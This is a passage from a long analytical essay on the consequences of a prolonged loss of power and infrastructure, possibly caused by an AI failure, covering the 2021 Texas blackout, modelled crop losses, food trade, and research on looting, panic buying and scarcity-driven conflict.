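| 3 months | Emergency oil stocks, if imports stop | Importing members of the International Energy Agency | The agency's rules |
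| 4–7 months | Food reserves | World | Moersdorf and colleagues |
| 16 months | Diesel, if only farms use it | World | Calculated above |

Each row assumes that everything else still works, so the real deadlines may be shorter. A hospital with four days of diesel and one day of water has to start moving patients after one day. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires them to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but not to store 96 hours of fuel. A hospital can meet the rule by planning to send its patients elsewhere, which is sensible after a local flood but useless if every hospital in the region needs to do the same.

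Panic buying could shorten the deadlines further, because it raises daily use just as resupply stops. But the food shoppers buy is still available in their kitchens, where it may last longer than it would have in the shop, although families who arrived late or had no cash go without.

Some patients also depend on regular treatment or medicine. Most people on dialysis need treatment about three times a week, and each session uses electricity and a lot of clean water. According to American regulators, insulin keeps for about 28 days at room temperature, so a diabetic with a full supply would be fairly safe in a week-long blackout but in grave danger in a three-month one.

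Water is harder to replace than food because people need much more of it. Relief agencies plan on at least 15 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing. For a city of a million people, that comes to 15,000 tonnes a day, or 600 tankers carrying 25 tonnes each. The same people could live for a day on about 580 tonnes of grain, which would fit in 24 lorries. A government with little fuel could feed a city by lorry for a long time, but to supply it with water, it would have to get the pumps going again.

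### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021, Texas ran short of electricity, gas and water in the same week, and each shortage made the others worse. Freezing weather disabled power stations of every kind, along with the wells and processing plants that supplied many of them with gas. From the morning of 15 February until the afternoon of the 17th, the grid operator ERCOT was short of an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half the state's record winter demand.

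The *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, by the US federal energy regulator and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains how shortages of electricity and gas made each other worse. Gas wells froze, and some power stations ran short of fuel. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered local utilities to cut off customers to bring demand down to the remaining supply. Utilities exempt hospitals and other critical customers from these cuts, but most of the gas facilities surveyed were not on the exempt lists. Some utilities therefore cut power to facilities that produced or processed gas, which left power stations with less fuel and led to more cuts. By 17 February, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had fallen to less than half its January average.

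The investigators could not determine how much of that fall came from the loop, because the storm also froze wells directly and brought down power lines. Across Texas and its neighbours, freezing caused 44% of the failures at power stations and problems with gas supply caused 27%, so a perfect list of protected customers would not have prevented the emergency, but it would have removed one cause at almost no cost. A learned model that used the same faulty lists to choose which customers to cut off would have made the same mistake faster.

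The Texas grid came within minutes of a total blackout in the early hours of 15 February. American grids normally run at 60 hertz, but at 1:51 a.m. the frequency in Texas dropped below 59.4. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of generation, and the rest of the grid would probably have shut down too. ERCOT had already ordered 5,000 megawatts of power cuts, and at 1:55 it ordered 3,500 more. The frequency fell as low as 59.304 hertz but was back above 59.4 after four minutes and 23 seconds.

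Bill Magness, ERCOT's chief executive at the time, said that week that a total blackout could have lasted for weeks or even months. Spain and Puerto Rico each restored power within about two days of a grid collapse in 2025, but in mild weather and with working fuel supplies. Crews in Texas would have had to restart power stations that had just frozen, using gas from wells that had no electricity. Magness was defending the decision to cut off people's power, so his upper figure may be too high.

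By the evening of 15 February ERCOT had cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand. Utilities had meant to rotate the cuts so that each neighbourhood would lose power only briefly. But they had to exclude protected customers and the quarter of demand that ERCOT reserves for automatic disconnection in an emergency, which left too few circuits to rotate between. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days.

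Water supplies failed soon after. After losing its gas supply, the city of Denton cut power to its own pumping stations. Elsewhere pipes burst, and staff could not get to work on icy roads. In its *After-Action Review of Public Water Systems and Winter Storm Uri* (2021), the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, counted 1,985 water systems that told customers to boil their water. At the peak these notices covered 16,351,788 people, more than half the state's population, and many of them had no power to boil water. More than half of the affected systems were already subject to rules on emergency power or preparedness plans. Most were small, with fewer than 3,300 customers, which may partly explain why the rules did not help more.

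Texas eventually counted 246 deaths. According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 people died of cold, 125 of them aged 60 or over. Another 25 died because existing illnesses got worse, for instance when they could not get dialysis or oxygen. Road accidents killed 22 people, carbon monoxide poisoning killed 19, and the others died in fires or falls. The state's categories did not include hunger or thirst, as the timeline would suggest for a four-day outage.

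The official death count is probably too low. BuzzFeed News (2021) compared deaths in Texas with the number expected for the time of year and published its data and code. It estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978 (KUT, 2021). Neighbouring states that had the same storm but no widespread blackouts showed no such rise, so the blackouts probably caused much of the increase in Texas.

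Frail people are at risk even when someone is looking after them. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes reported losing power or water, and it linked that loss to a death rate 0.13 percentage points higher. Spain recorded 84 more deaths than expected the day after the much shorter Iberian blackout of April 2025, and 83 more the day after that, according to *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*. The estimates for each day range from about 20 to about 145, and they can't show which deaths the blackout caused. But the excess is many times the seven or so deaths in Spain that news reports linked to the blackout.

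### Harvests without electricity

Texas got its power back before hunger could become a problem. Moersdorf and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, a worldwide, lasting loss of electricity and of the industry that depends on it, which they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss. They list solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic so deadly that people stay away from work as possible causes, but do not consider a failure of AI.

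Their model covers maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories in the human diet. It divides the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell it uses the amount of nitrogen from fertiliser and manure, the amount of pesticide, the share of land under irrigation and whether farmers use machinery, along with classes of temperature, moisture and soil. The expected yield μ then follows from

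ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is one of these inputs or conditions, and each β measures how strongly it goes with yield. The model is a generalised linear model with a gamma distribution, which suits quantities that can't be negative and have a few very high values. Because the equation uses a logarithm, losses from different inputs multiply. Going from full irrigation to none cuts maize yields by 40% in the model. If losing another input cut them by 20%, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the harvest.

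Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the β values from 80% of the cells and checked them on the other 20%. They then changed the inputs to represent two phases. In the first year, farmers have diesel but no electric pumps for irrigation, and only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide. From the second year, they have no diesel, fertiliser or pesticide. Cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure is the only source of added nitrogen.

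| Crop | Fit (McFadden's ρ²) | Loss in the first year | Loss in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 0.47 | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 0.40 | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 0.36 | 37% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 0.32 | 15% | 42% |

On McFadden's scale, 0 means the inputs do not help to predict yields, and statisticians regard 0.2 to 0.4 as an excellent fit. The score is not the share of variation the model explains.

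Losses are largest where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% later. Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. Africa loses about 26% in both periods, because many of its farmers use few of these inputs. Some areas, including parts of central Europe, lose up to 75%.

The losses could well be larger. The model leaves out seed supply, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge, which Moersdorf and colleagues consider the three most important omissions. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year, and seed companies would have stopped work. The model also omits tools, people leaving their homes, and the health and feed of draft animals. An earlier estimate, based on yields returning to pre-industrial levels, was a 60% loss.

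Another problem is that the model estimates the effect of losing an input, such as fertiliser, by comparing farms that use a lot of it with farms that use little. The data include no farm that suddenly lost its supply. A farmer in Iowa who has never ploughed with cattle would probably do worse at first than one who always has. But farms with little fertiliser also tend to have poorer roads and less credit, so the model may attribute to a lack of fertiliser losses that come from poverty. For rice, it predicts that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which shows how misleading such comparisons can be.

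Whether any of this applies to a failure of AI depends on how long the power stays off. Moersdorf and colleagues consider long outages caused by physical damage, because large transformers take 12 to 24 months to make. If an AI controller failed but left the transformers intact, crews would probably restore most of the grid long before the fertiliser ran out. Florian Ulrich Jehn, one of Moersdorf's co-authors, told Advanced Science News in *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (2024) that many of the worst predictions would not come true if power returned within a few months. An attack that burned out transformers could keep the power off for longer than that.

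### Food trade after the loss

Many countries can't feed themselves without imports, even in a good year. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied the later-year losses to a network of trade in the same four crops. It assumed that a country's exports to each customer fall by the same percentage as its yield. Most countries would then lose between 25% and 50% of their food imports, with China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt among those losing the most wheat. Most countries would keep roughly the same trading partners, because the losses hit nearly every exporter.

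This is close to a best case. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 40%, to 60 tonnes, in the model it still exports 18 tonnes and keeps 42. A real government would probably ban exports, because 60 tonnes is less than its people used to eat, and its customers would then lose all of their imports from it instead of 40%. Jehn and colleagues expect such bans and describe their results as the least change to expect. They also leave out the loss of transport, though ships need fuel and ports need power.

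### Could the remaining harvest feed everyone?

There might be just enough food for everyone if people ate the crops that are now used for animal feed and biofuels. Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that 36% of the calories in the world's crops go to animal feed and 9% to biofuels and other industrial uses. Only about 12% of the calories in feed end up in meat, milk and eggs.

The table gives a rough balance in kilocalories per person per day. It divides the 2022 harvests of the four crops among eight billion people and applies Moersdorf's modelled losses. The other crops, such as potatoes, cassava, barley, sugar and oilseeds, add very roughly 1,700 kilocalories. Nobody has modelled their losses in the same way, so the table uses assumed losses of 30% in the first year and 45% after that.

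| Source of calories | Today | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 1,430 | 1,000 | 740 |
| Wheat | 940 | 590 | 490 |
| Rice | 640 | 440 | 420 |
| Soybeans | 530 | 450 | 310 |
| Other crops | 1,700 | 1,190 | 940 |
| Total | 5,240 | 3,670 | 2,900 |
| Left after 25% for seed, spoilage and waste | 3,930 | 2,750 | 2,180 |

Relief agencies plan on about 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. The first year's food supply is comfortably above that, and food reserves and slaughtered livestock would add to it. In later years the surplus is under 4%, much smaller than the errors in the estimate. If spoilage and waste took a third of the crop instead of a quarter, food would fall 8% short. People who plough, weed and haul water by hand also need more than 2,100 kilocalories.

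If animals and biofuel plants kept their usual share, people would have only about 1,300 kilocalories a day in the later years, including animal products, and a great many would starve. So farmers would have to slaughter most of their pigs and chickens early, while grain was still plentiful. That is a lot to ask in the first weeks, when nobody knows how long the power will be off and a farmer who kills the herd may be ruined if the power returns in a month. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist at Wageningen University, told Advanced Science News that farming is "not a command-and-control sector" and that farm households respond to economic incentives. He was criticising organic farming as a remedy, but the point applies here too. With payment systems down, a government might only be able to promise farmers compensation later.

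The balance also holds only if surplus countries share their food with everyone else and somebody can move it. Moersdorf and colleagues similarly assume that enough transport survives to supply farmers and distribute food. Without that transport, the world average doesn't show whether any one country would have enough. The maize, wheat and soybeans that the United States harvested in 2022 contained about 15,800 kilocalories per American per day. After a 48% loss, and with a quarter of the rest wasted, nearly three times what each person needs would remain. Egypt imports much of its wheat, so people there could go hungry even if the world as a whole had plenty.

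### Would 90% of Americans die?

Writers on threats to the power grid often claim that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of a nationwide blackout. The claim goes back to a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, where Maryland congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read in manuscript. In the novel, a nuclear explosion high above the country destroys its electronics and most of the population dies. Bartlett asked William Graham, chair of a commission Congress had set up to study such attacks, whether this was realistic.

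Graham replied that the figure was in the right range. He admitted that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people, most of whom do not produce their own food. But people had once lived without modern infrastructure, and he thought that about 30 million, or 10%, could survive in a basically rural economy. In 2014 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, and Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked for the commission, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the commission had estimated deaths of up to 90%. The commission's published reports of 2004 and 2008 do not include a calculation of that number.

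Graham's answer was a rough guess from history, and the history does not support it well. About 31 million people lived in the United States in 1860, but the land could have fed more, since the country was exporting food and settlers were still clearing farmland. By 1910 there were 92 million Americans, and the country still exported grain with almost no tractors, synthetic fertiliser or electricity on its farms. But it had more than 20 million horses and mules, steam railways and many people who knew how to farm, none of which the country could recreate in a year today. Past populations therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many would survive.

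Grain stocks are a better guide to the first year. On 1 September 2022, just before the new maize harvest, the US Department of Agriculture counted about 35 million tonnes of maize and 48 million tonnes of wheat in store. By the formula at the start of this section, that would feed 333 million people 2,100 kilocalories a day for about 400 days without resupply. Most of the grain was far from the big coastal cities, and people would need mills, or at least pots and fuel, to eat it. But if they could get it and prepare it, there would be enough to prevent starvation on the scale of the claim.

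Deaths from lack of medical treatment would come sooner and be harder to avoid. About half a million Americans depend on dialysis, and around two million have type 1 diabetes and need insulin to live, which together is less than 1% of the population. Dirty water could kill many more, particularly in cities where sewage pumps had stopped, and so could cold in a northern winter. A year without power might well kill millions, perhaps tens of millions, although nobody has a sound method for estimating the number. It would kill 300 million only if transport and public order failed almost everywhere for most of the year, and nobody managed to get water to the cities or grain out of the silos.

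## Do people fight when supplies run short?

In emergencies that last days, people mostly help one another, although there have been serious exceptions. The evidence on shortages that last months is weaker, but it suggests that violence becomes more likely, mainly in poor countries with weak governments and long-standing divisions. Fighting would make shortages worse, because nobody will drive a lorry full of grain from Iowa to New York through places where people are fighting over food.

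### New York in 1977 and 2003

New York City lost power at about 9:30 p.m. on 13 July 1977, and again shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003. Each blackout lasted a little over a day. In 1977, looters ransacked 1,600 stores and arsonists set more than 1,000 fires, according to Time. Slate (2003) lists television sets, liquor, diamonds and 50 new Pontiacs among the stolen goods. Police made 3,776 arrests, though SouthGATV's *On the exact same day 42 years ago* cites a government-commissioned study that found close to 3,000, and EBSCO's *New York City blackout of 1977* gives a figure above 4,000.

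New York was largely calm during the 2003 blackout. Mayor Michael Bloomberg's count of one related death, reported the next morning, was far too low. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that about 90 more New Yorkers than usual had died, but mostly of illness, not violence.

Hunger can't explain the looting during the 1977 New York blackout, because it began almost at once, while people still had food at home. People have offered several other explanations, and the 2003 blackout provides a rough test of each.

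Poverty helps to explain which streets were looted in New York's 1977 blackout. Looting was worst in poor districts such as the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant. *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City* (Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) identified neighbourhood characteristics that predicted how much looting local stores suffered, so the blackout alone was not enough to cause it. But poverty can't explain why the city was calm in the 2003 blackout, because the census counted 20% of New Yorkers as poor in 1979 and 21% in 1999. A sudden decline in jobs and services may matter more than poverty itself. In 1977, according to Baruch College, the city was close to defaulting on its debts, unemployment was rising and public services were shrinking.

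**Policing.** New York had laid off thousands of police officers in 1975, and many off-duty officers failed to report on the night of the 1977 blackout. Lawrence Journal-World's *N.Y. avoids looting, mayhem of ’77* reports that a near-record number of officers stood on street corners and at junctions during the 2003 blackout. The historian Fred Siegel said in The New York Sun's *Sea Change* that the city had restored "a sense of civil order" since 1977. His claim is plausible, because the city had more than 1,500 murders in 1977 and about 600 in 2003, but it doesn't explain why ordinary crime had fallen.

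**Time of day** may partly explain why the 2003 blackout was calmer than the one in 1977, because in 2003 people had hours of daylight in which to get home. But darkness can't be the whole explanation. EBSCO reports that in some areas the 1977 looting spread further after sunrise, and New York's blackout of November 1965 was calm even though it also began after sunset. Looting may also depend on whether anyone is in the shops. Many were still open when the lights went out in 1965 and 2003, whereas in 1977 most owners had locked up and gone home.

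**Expected duration.** Nobody knew at the start of either blackout how long it would last, and the two lasted about equally long. No New York blackout has lasted long enough to show how people there would behave if they expected a month without power.

There have been too few blackouts, with too many differences between them, to tell how much each cause contributed. Small differences may also have large effects. In their 1979 book *Blackout Looting!*, Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter described experienced thieves who started within minutes, groups of teenagers who followed, and then ordinary residents who joined in when they saw that nobody was stopping the looting.

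The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this process in 1978. In a crowd of 100 people, one might loot even if nobody else does, another if one person already has, another if two have, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which sets off the second, then the third, until all 100 are looting. If the second person instead needed to see two others looting, the first would still loot but nobody would follow. A small difference between two crowds can therefore decide whether one person loots or 100 do. On this account, a few police officers or shopkeepers can prevent a lot of looting if they are there at the start, but far fewer people will give way to them an hour later.

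### Who panics in a disaster?

Sociologists who study disasters would have expected the calm of 2003. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, concluded in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (1994) that looting and violent crime are rare in the emergency period of a disaster, at least in Western countries. His later review, *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), describes panic and looting as "disaster myths" that field researchers had been unable to confirm since the early 1950s.

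Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, uses a dictionary definition of panic as excessive fear that leads to extravagant or ill-judged efforts to reach safety, so people can be terrified without panicking. In 1977 a fire killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. Most guests queued calmly at the exits, and some began to scream and push only when smoke and flames entered the room. Clarke argues that more people would have survived if they had hurried sooner. Quarantelli told Clarke that he had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic in nearly 700 field studies.

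Clarke admits that there is no statistical proof without a full survey of disasters. A more important weakness here is that in most floods and earthquakes, one survivor can help another without giving up something both need. In a shipwreck, though, there may be too few places in the lifeboats. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson examined 18 shipwrecks in 2012 and found that 61% of crew members survived, compared with 37% of male passengers, 27% of women and 15% of children. Strength and knowledge of the ship explain some of that gap, but the figures do not suggest that the strong usually put the weak first when safety was scarce.

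Officials may also behave worse than the public. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, propose that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, for instance, the company running the plant did not tell the public, or even some government officials, how serious the situation was, because it wanted to keep them calm. The argument is, as Clarke and Chess say, "evocative, not definitive", because they support it with chosen examples rather than a count of cases.

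New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, is the best-known case. The mayor and the police chief repeated stories of murders and rapes in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter. The *Times-Picayune* reported a month later that officials had expected to find some 200 bodies there but found six, none of them murder victims. Four people had died naturally, one of an overdose and one in an apparent suicide.

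The false reports caused harm. On 31 August the mayor moved 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to stopping looters, while people were still waiting on rooftops. Police from the suburb of Gretna turned back people trying to leave the city on foot across a bridge. On 4 September, New Orleans police shot six unarmed people on another bridge, killing two.

But some of the reports were true. People looted shops for televisions as well as food and water, and the criminologists Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper found a higher burglary rate in the month after the storm than in the month before. The sociologists are right that the public behaves far better than films suggest, but they overstate their case when they call looting a myth.

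### Concepción in 2010

Chile had far more looting than most of this research would predict. An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck before dawn on 27 February 2010 and cut off power, water and telephones in the city of Concepción. Within hours people were breaking into supermarkets, taking food and nappies, then televisions and washing machines. Some of the looters had arrived in good cars. The government hesitated, then sent more than 10,000 soldiers to the region and imposed a curfew that at one point lasted 18 hours a day. The looting died down within a few days.

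Scarcity seems to have played a part here, unlike in New York. The supermarkets were full but shut, nobody had announced when they would open, and families had no water. Breaking a door to get milk is fairly understandable in that situation, but hunger doesn't explain why people took washing machines. As in Granovetter's model, the people who took food may have made it easier for others to take other goods.

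Residents of Concepción also heard rumours that mobs from other districts were coming to rob their homes. Most of the mobs never came, but residents built barricades and guarded them at night with sticks and guns.

Quarantelli knew of exceptions like this. He had studied mass looting on the Caribbean island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and attributed it to a combination of extreme damage, deep inequality, high everyday crime and ineffective police. Chile had too few police for the first two days, though they were not generally ineffective. When another large earthquake struck northern Chile in 2014, the government sent troops at once and there was little looting. That earthquake did much less damage, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that sending troops early made the difference.

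### The buying rush of November 2026

The newest evidence comes from the United States, where shoppers stocked up in the autumn of 2026 without any general shortage. *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out by the evening of 15 November. Shoppers were also buying more rice, canned goods, water, paper products and batteries. *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages* (Mion, 2026) adds propane and camping gear. In *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026), the emergency-supplies retailer Survival Frog says that its sales between 27 October and 16 November were 450% higher than in the preceding weeks, and that most of the recent buyers were new customers.

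The buying began more than two weeks before Microsoft's email and the air traffic control network failed on 12 and 13 November, although news outlets blamed those failures in their headlines. Costco's finance chief dated the increase in buying to late October and linked it to "a variety of concerns on social media", according to Inland News Today's *Costco shoppers panic-buy water, generators after freak outages* (2026). On 22 October the British government had urged households to store three days of supplies. Reports followed within days that the Pentagon wanted its main bases to be able to run for 90 days on their own, and Lotz found that this plan had fed rumours of a 90-day national blackout. The outages probably prolonged a rush that official advice and rumours had started.

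The rush was also smaller than 450% suggests, because a specialist shop that normally sells to a few enthusiasts can multiply its sales without much effect on the country. Analysts at Mizuho, an investment bank, estimated that Costco's American sales were growing by 11% to 12% a year at the end of October and in early November, up from 8.1% before. Lichtenberg notes that holiday shopping may explain part of the increase. On one day in March 2020, by contrast, sales of toilet paper were 734% higher than a year earlier.

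Neither Lotz nor Lichtenberg mentions any violence. MEGA 99.3's *Thank You, Yakima! No Sign of Another Toilet Paper Shortage* (2026) describes a shopper in Yakima, Washington, who went looking for empty shelves and found that things looked fairly normal. This is one shopper's account of one town, but riots in supermarkets would have made the national news. The episode is weak evidence about real scarcity, because nearly everyone could still buy food.

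### How sensible shoppers can empty a shop

Most of this behaviour is not panic by Clarke's definition, though people often call it panic buying. Suppose an extra pack of toilet paper costs a household $1 in storage space and tied-up money, and running out would cause $20 of trouble. Buying the extra pack makes sense if the chance of finding the shelf empty next week is above 5%. But each household that buys extra packs raises that chance for everyone else.

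A hypothetical town has 10,000 households that each use one pack a week. Its shops hold 10,000 packs and will receive another 10,000 during the week, so they can sell 20,000 that week.

| Share of households that buy three packs instead of one | Packs wanted | Packs available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 60% | 22,000 | 20,000 |

At 60%, shoppers want 2,000 packs more than the shops have, although nobody is using more toilet paper and the factory has not missed a delivery. People who then see a photograph of an empty shelf have good reason to buy extra too. The town can therefore settle into either normal shopping or a rush, because it makes sense for each person to do what they expect others to do. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that bank runs work in the same way.

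A limit of two packs per household would prevent the shortage, because 10,000 households could buy at most 20,000 packs. It would also remove the reason to rush, since everyone could see that enough would be left.

A mistaken belief can start a rush to buy. During a strike at American ports in 2024, shoppers stocked up on toilet paper even though most of it is made in the United States (Fortune, 2024). News of a shortage may not be enough to start a rush. In an experiment described in *News about shortages only triggers stockpiling when shoppers start searching online* (Dolan, 2026), 183 Italians read an invented article about eggs. Those who read that eggs were scarce planned to buy 11.6 on average, against 9.2 for those who read that eggs were plentiful. But in the paper's other data, which covered five years of purchases by 500 shoppers in Albania, news coverage was associated with larger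 shopping baskets only when people were also searching online for information about shortages. People may search because they are already worried, so this does not show that a search engine failure would calm shoppers.

### Does scarcity cause wars?

Stockpiling is a problem of days or weeks. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon studied the effects of scarcity that lasts for years, most fully in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994) and a 1999 book. He wrote about cropland, water, forests and fish, which he compared to a pie. The pie can shrink, as when soil washes away. More people can share it, or some people can take so much that others have too little.

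Homer-Dixon argued that these pressures combine. When cropland runs short, powerful groups use the law or force to take the best of it, and the poor move to steep hillsides or city slums, where they damage the land further or compete with the people already there. Farm incomes fall, people migrate, and the government loses tax revenue just as more people need its help. Violence follows when people have a grievance, a group to organise them and a government too weak to stop them. He expected riots, insurgencies and ethnic clashes within countries, but found little evidence that states go to war over such resources.

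The main objection is that his group chose cases that had both scarcity and violence. Such cases can show how scarcity might lead to violence, but not how often it does, because they leave out the places that ran short of land or water and stayed peaceful. His group was also more careful than some of its readers. In a 1996 study, it concluded that scarcity had played only a limited part in Rwanda's 1994 genocide.

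*Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013), by Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel, combined the results of 60 earlier studies. It used studies that compared a population with itself at different times, because countries such as Norway and Nigeria differ in many ways besides climate. For each change of one standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, the median estimate was a 4% rise in violence between individuals and a 14% rise in conflict between groups, which included riots as well as civil wars. A typical place has a change at least that large in about one year in six.

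These are relative changes. If a country had a 2% chance of a civil war starting in a normal year, a 14% rise would bring it to 2.28%. That difference matters across many countries and decades, but nobody in that country would notice it.

Halvard Buhaug and 25 colleagues objected in *One effect to rule them all?* (2014) that many of the 60 studies used overlapping data on the same African wars, so they were not independent confirmations. They also argued that Hsiang and his co-authors had averaged over very different kinds of event and chosen an unrepresentative set of studies. Using a wider set of results on civil conflict, Buhaug's group found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied that the critics had made statistical errors and that the critics' data, correctly handled, still showed a positive effect.

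In 2019, Katharine Mach led an assessment by 11 experts, including researchers from both camps. They agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, and their best estimates of its share of the risk over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%. They judged poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and recent violence to be much more important.

None of this research measures what would happen if a country lost 40% of its harvest along with its electricity. Hot weather affects tempers as well as crops, and the shocks in the data are mostly small. Scaling the 14% figure up to a much larger shock would be guesswork, because violence might rise steeply beyond some level of hardship, or people might become too weak and scattered to organise it.

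### Food prices and riots

Food price rises are a closer comparison to losing AI-managed infrastructure, because prices can double within months. When world food prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, riots broke out in dozens of countries, and Haiti's prime minister lost his job. Prices peaked again in early 2011, during the Arab uprisings.

Food prices and unrest may have risen together twice by chance, and unrest can itself raise prices by disrupting farms and ports. Marc Bellemare addressed the second problem in *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest* (2015), using monthly data for 1990 to 2011. He looked at the part of each price change that natural disasters could predict, since unrest doesn't cause droughts or earthquakes. He found that higher food prices led to more unrest, but larger price swings did not.

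A food riot is very different from a civil war, though. Rioters usually target a government or a merchant, and they often want a fair price restored. E. P. Thompson found in 1971 that eighteenth-century English crowds sometimes seized grain, sold it at what they considered a just price and gave the money to the owner. Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard found in 2015 that high world food prices led to more protest in democracies than in autocracies, perhaps because people protest where they think it will work.

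People can also starve without fighting. Amartya Sen, in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), described the Bengal famine of 1943, in which perhaps three million people died. Many starved near shops that had food, because they could not afford it and the police protected the shops. A lack of riots therefore does not show that a government is distributing food well.

### The security dilemma

Fighting can begin even when nobody wants it. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. A group that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who can't tell whether the weapons are for defence, so they arm too. In 1993, Barry Posen applied the idea to groups in a collapsing state, such as the Serbs and Croats in Yugoslavia, who could no longer rely on a government to protect them from each other.

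Take two villages that share a grain store. Each can keep to the agreement or try to seize the store at night. Suppose the outcomes for one village have these values:

| | Other village shares | Other village seizes |
|---|---|---|
| This village shares | 10 | −10 |
| This village seizes | 8 | 4 |

Sharing is the best outcome for both, because fighting wastes grain and lives. But a village that shares while its neighbour seizes will starve. If p is the chance that the other village will seize the store, sharing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p. Seizing is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p, or 8 − 4p. Sharing is better only if

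10 − 20p > 8 − 4p

which means that p must be below 1/8. A village that sees even a 13% chance of an attack does better to attack, although it would rather have peace. The neighbours can work this out too, and their fear of a pre-emptive attack raises p further.

A government can make sharing the better choice more often by punishing robbery or by guaranteeing rations to its victims. If police or soldiers impose a penalty of 3 on any village that seizes grain, the limit on p rises from 12.5% to about 31%. If the government instead guarantees a ration to a village that is robbed, raising its outcome from −10 to 0, the limit rises to 33%. With both measures, sharing is better as long as p is below 83%. The two together raise the limit much more than either does alone, because policing makes robbery less attractive and rationing makes it less deadly to trust a neighbour. The values are invented,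 but the pattern holds for many others.

Old divisions raise p. Two villages that fought a war twenty years ago are more likely to see a barricade as a threat than two that share a football team. Rumours also raise p, as they did in Concepción, and they are hard to check if the telephones are dead. Nina von Uexkull and colleagues reported in 2016 that drought made continuing violence more likely among groups in Africa and Asia that depended on farming or that governments had shut out of power, mostly in very poor countries. For other groups it made little difference.

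The strength of the state matters at least as much. James Fearon and David Laitin studied civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and estimated that a country near the bottom of the income scale had an 18% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 1% for a country near the top. Once they took income into account, ethnic diversity did not predict civil war. They thought income mattered largely because it reflects how well a government can police its territory. On that explanation, a rich country would lose much of its protection if its government could no longer pay its police, fuel their cars or reach them by radio.

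Rationing needs some preparation too. Britain began to ration butter, bacon and sugar in January 1940, a little over three months after registering the whole population for identity cards. Most people accepted the system because it treated them roughly equally, although there was a black market. A government today holds its population records on computers. If those computers failed and it had no copy it could read without them, it would have to start by finding out who lived where.

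### From days to months

People's good behaviour in a two-day blackout is weak evidence of how they would behave in the sixth week of one. After two days, most people still have food at home, and they expect the lights to come back and the courts to reopen. Anyone who robs a neighbour will still have to live next door to them afterwards. Lorries are also bringing supplies from places that still have power. If a shared fault stopped the power, telephones and payments across a continent, there might be no such places.

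Police and soldiers may leave their posts to look after their families. Disaster researchers find that emergency workers seldom do this, but their evidence comes mostly from short events. In New Orleans, about 250 police officers, or 15% of the force, left without permission in the days after Hurricane Katrina. Nobody knows how many would leave after two months without pay, if their children were short of food.

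The cause of a disaster may also affect how people treat one another. Sociologists distinguish "altruistic" communities, in which survivors help one another, from "corrosive" ones, in which arguments about blame and compensation divide people for years. Clarke (2003) reconsiders both ideas in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, and claims only that panic is rare "at least in the United States". Corrosive communities are more typical of oil spills and toxic waste than of storms. A failure of AI would be somebody's fault, and people might disagree bitterly about whose, especially if those in charge had switched the AI off on purpose.

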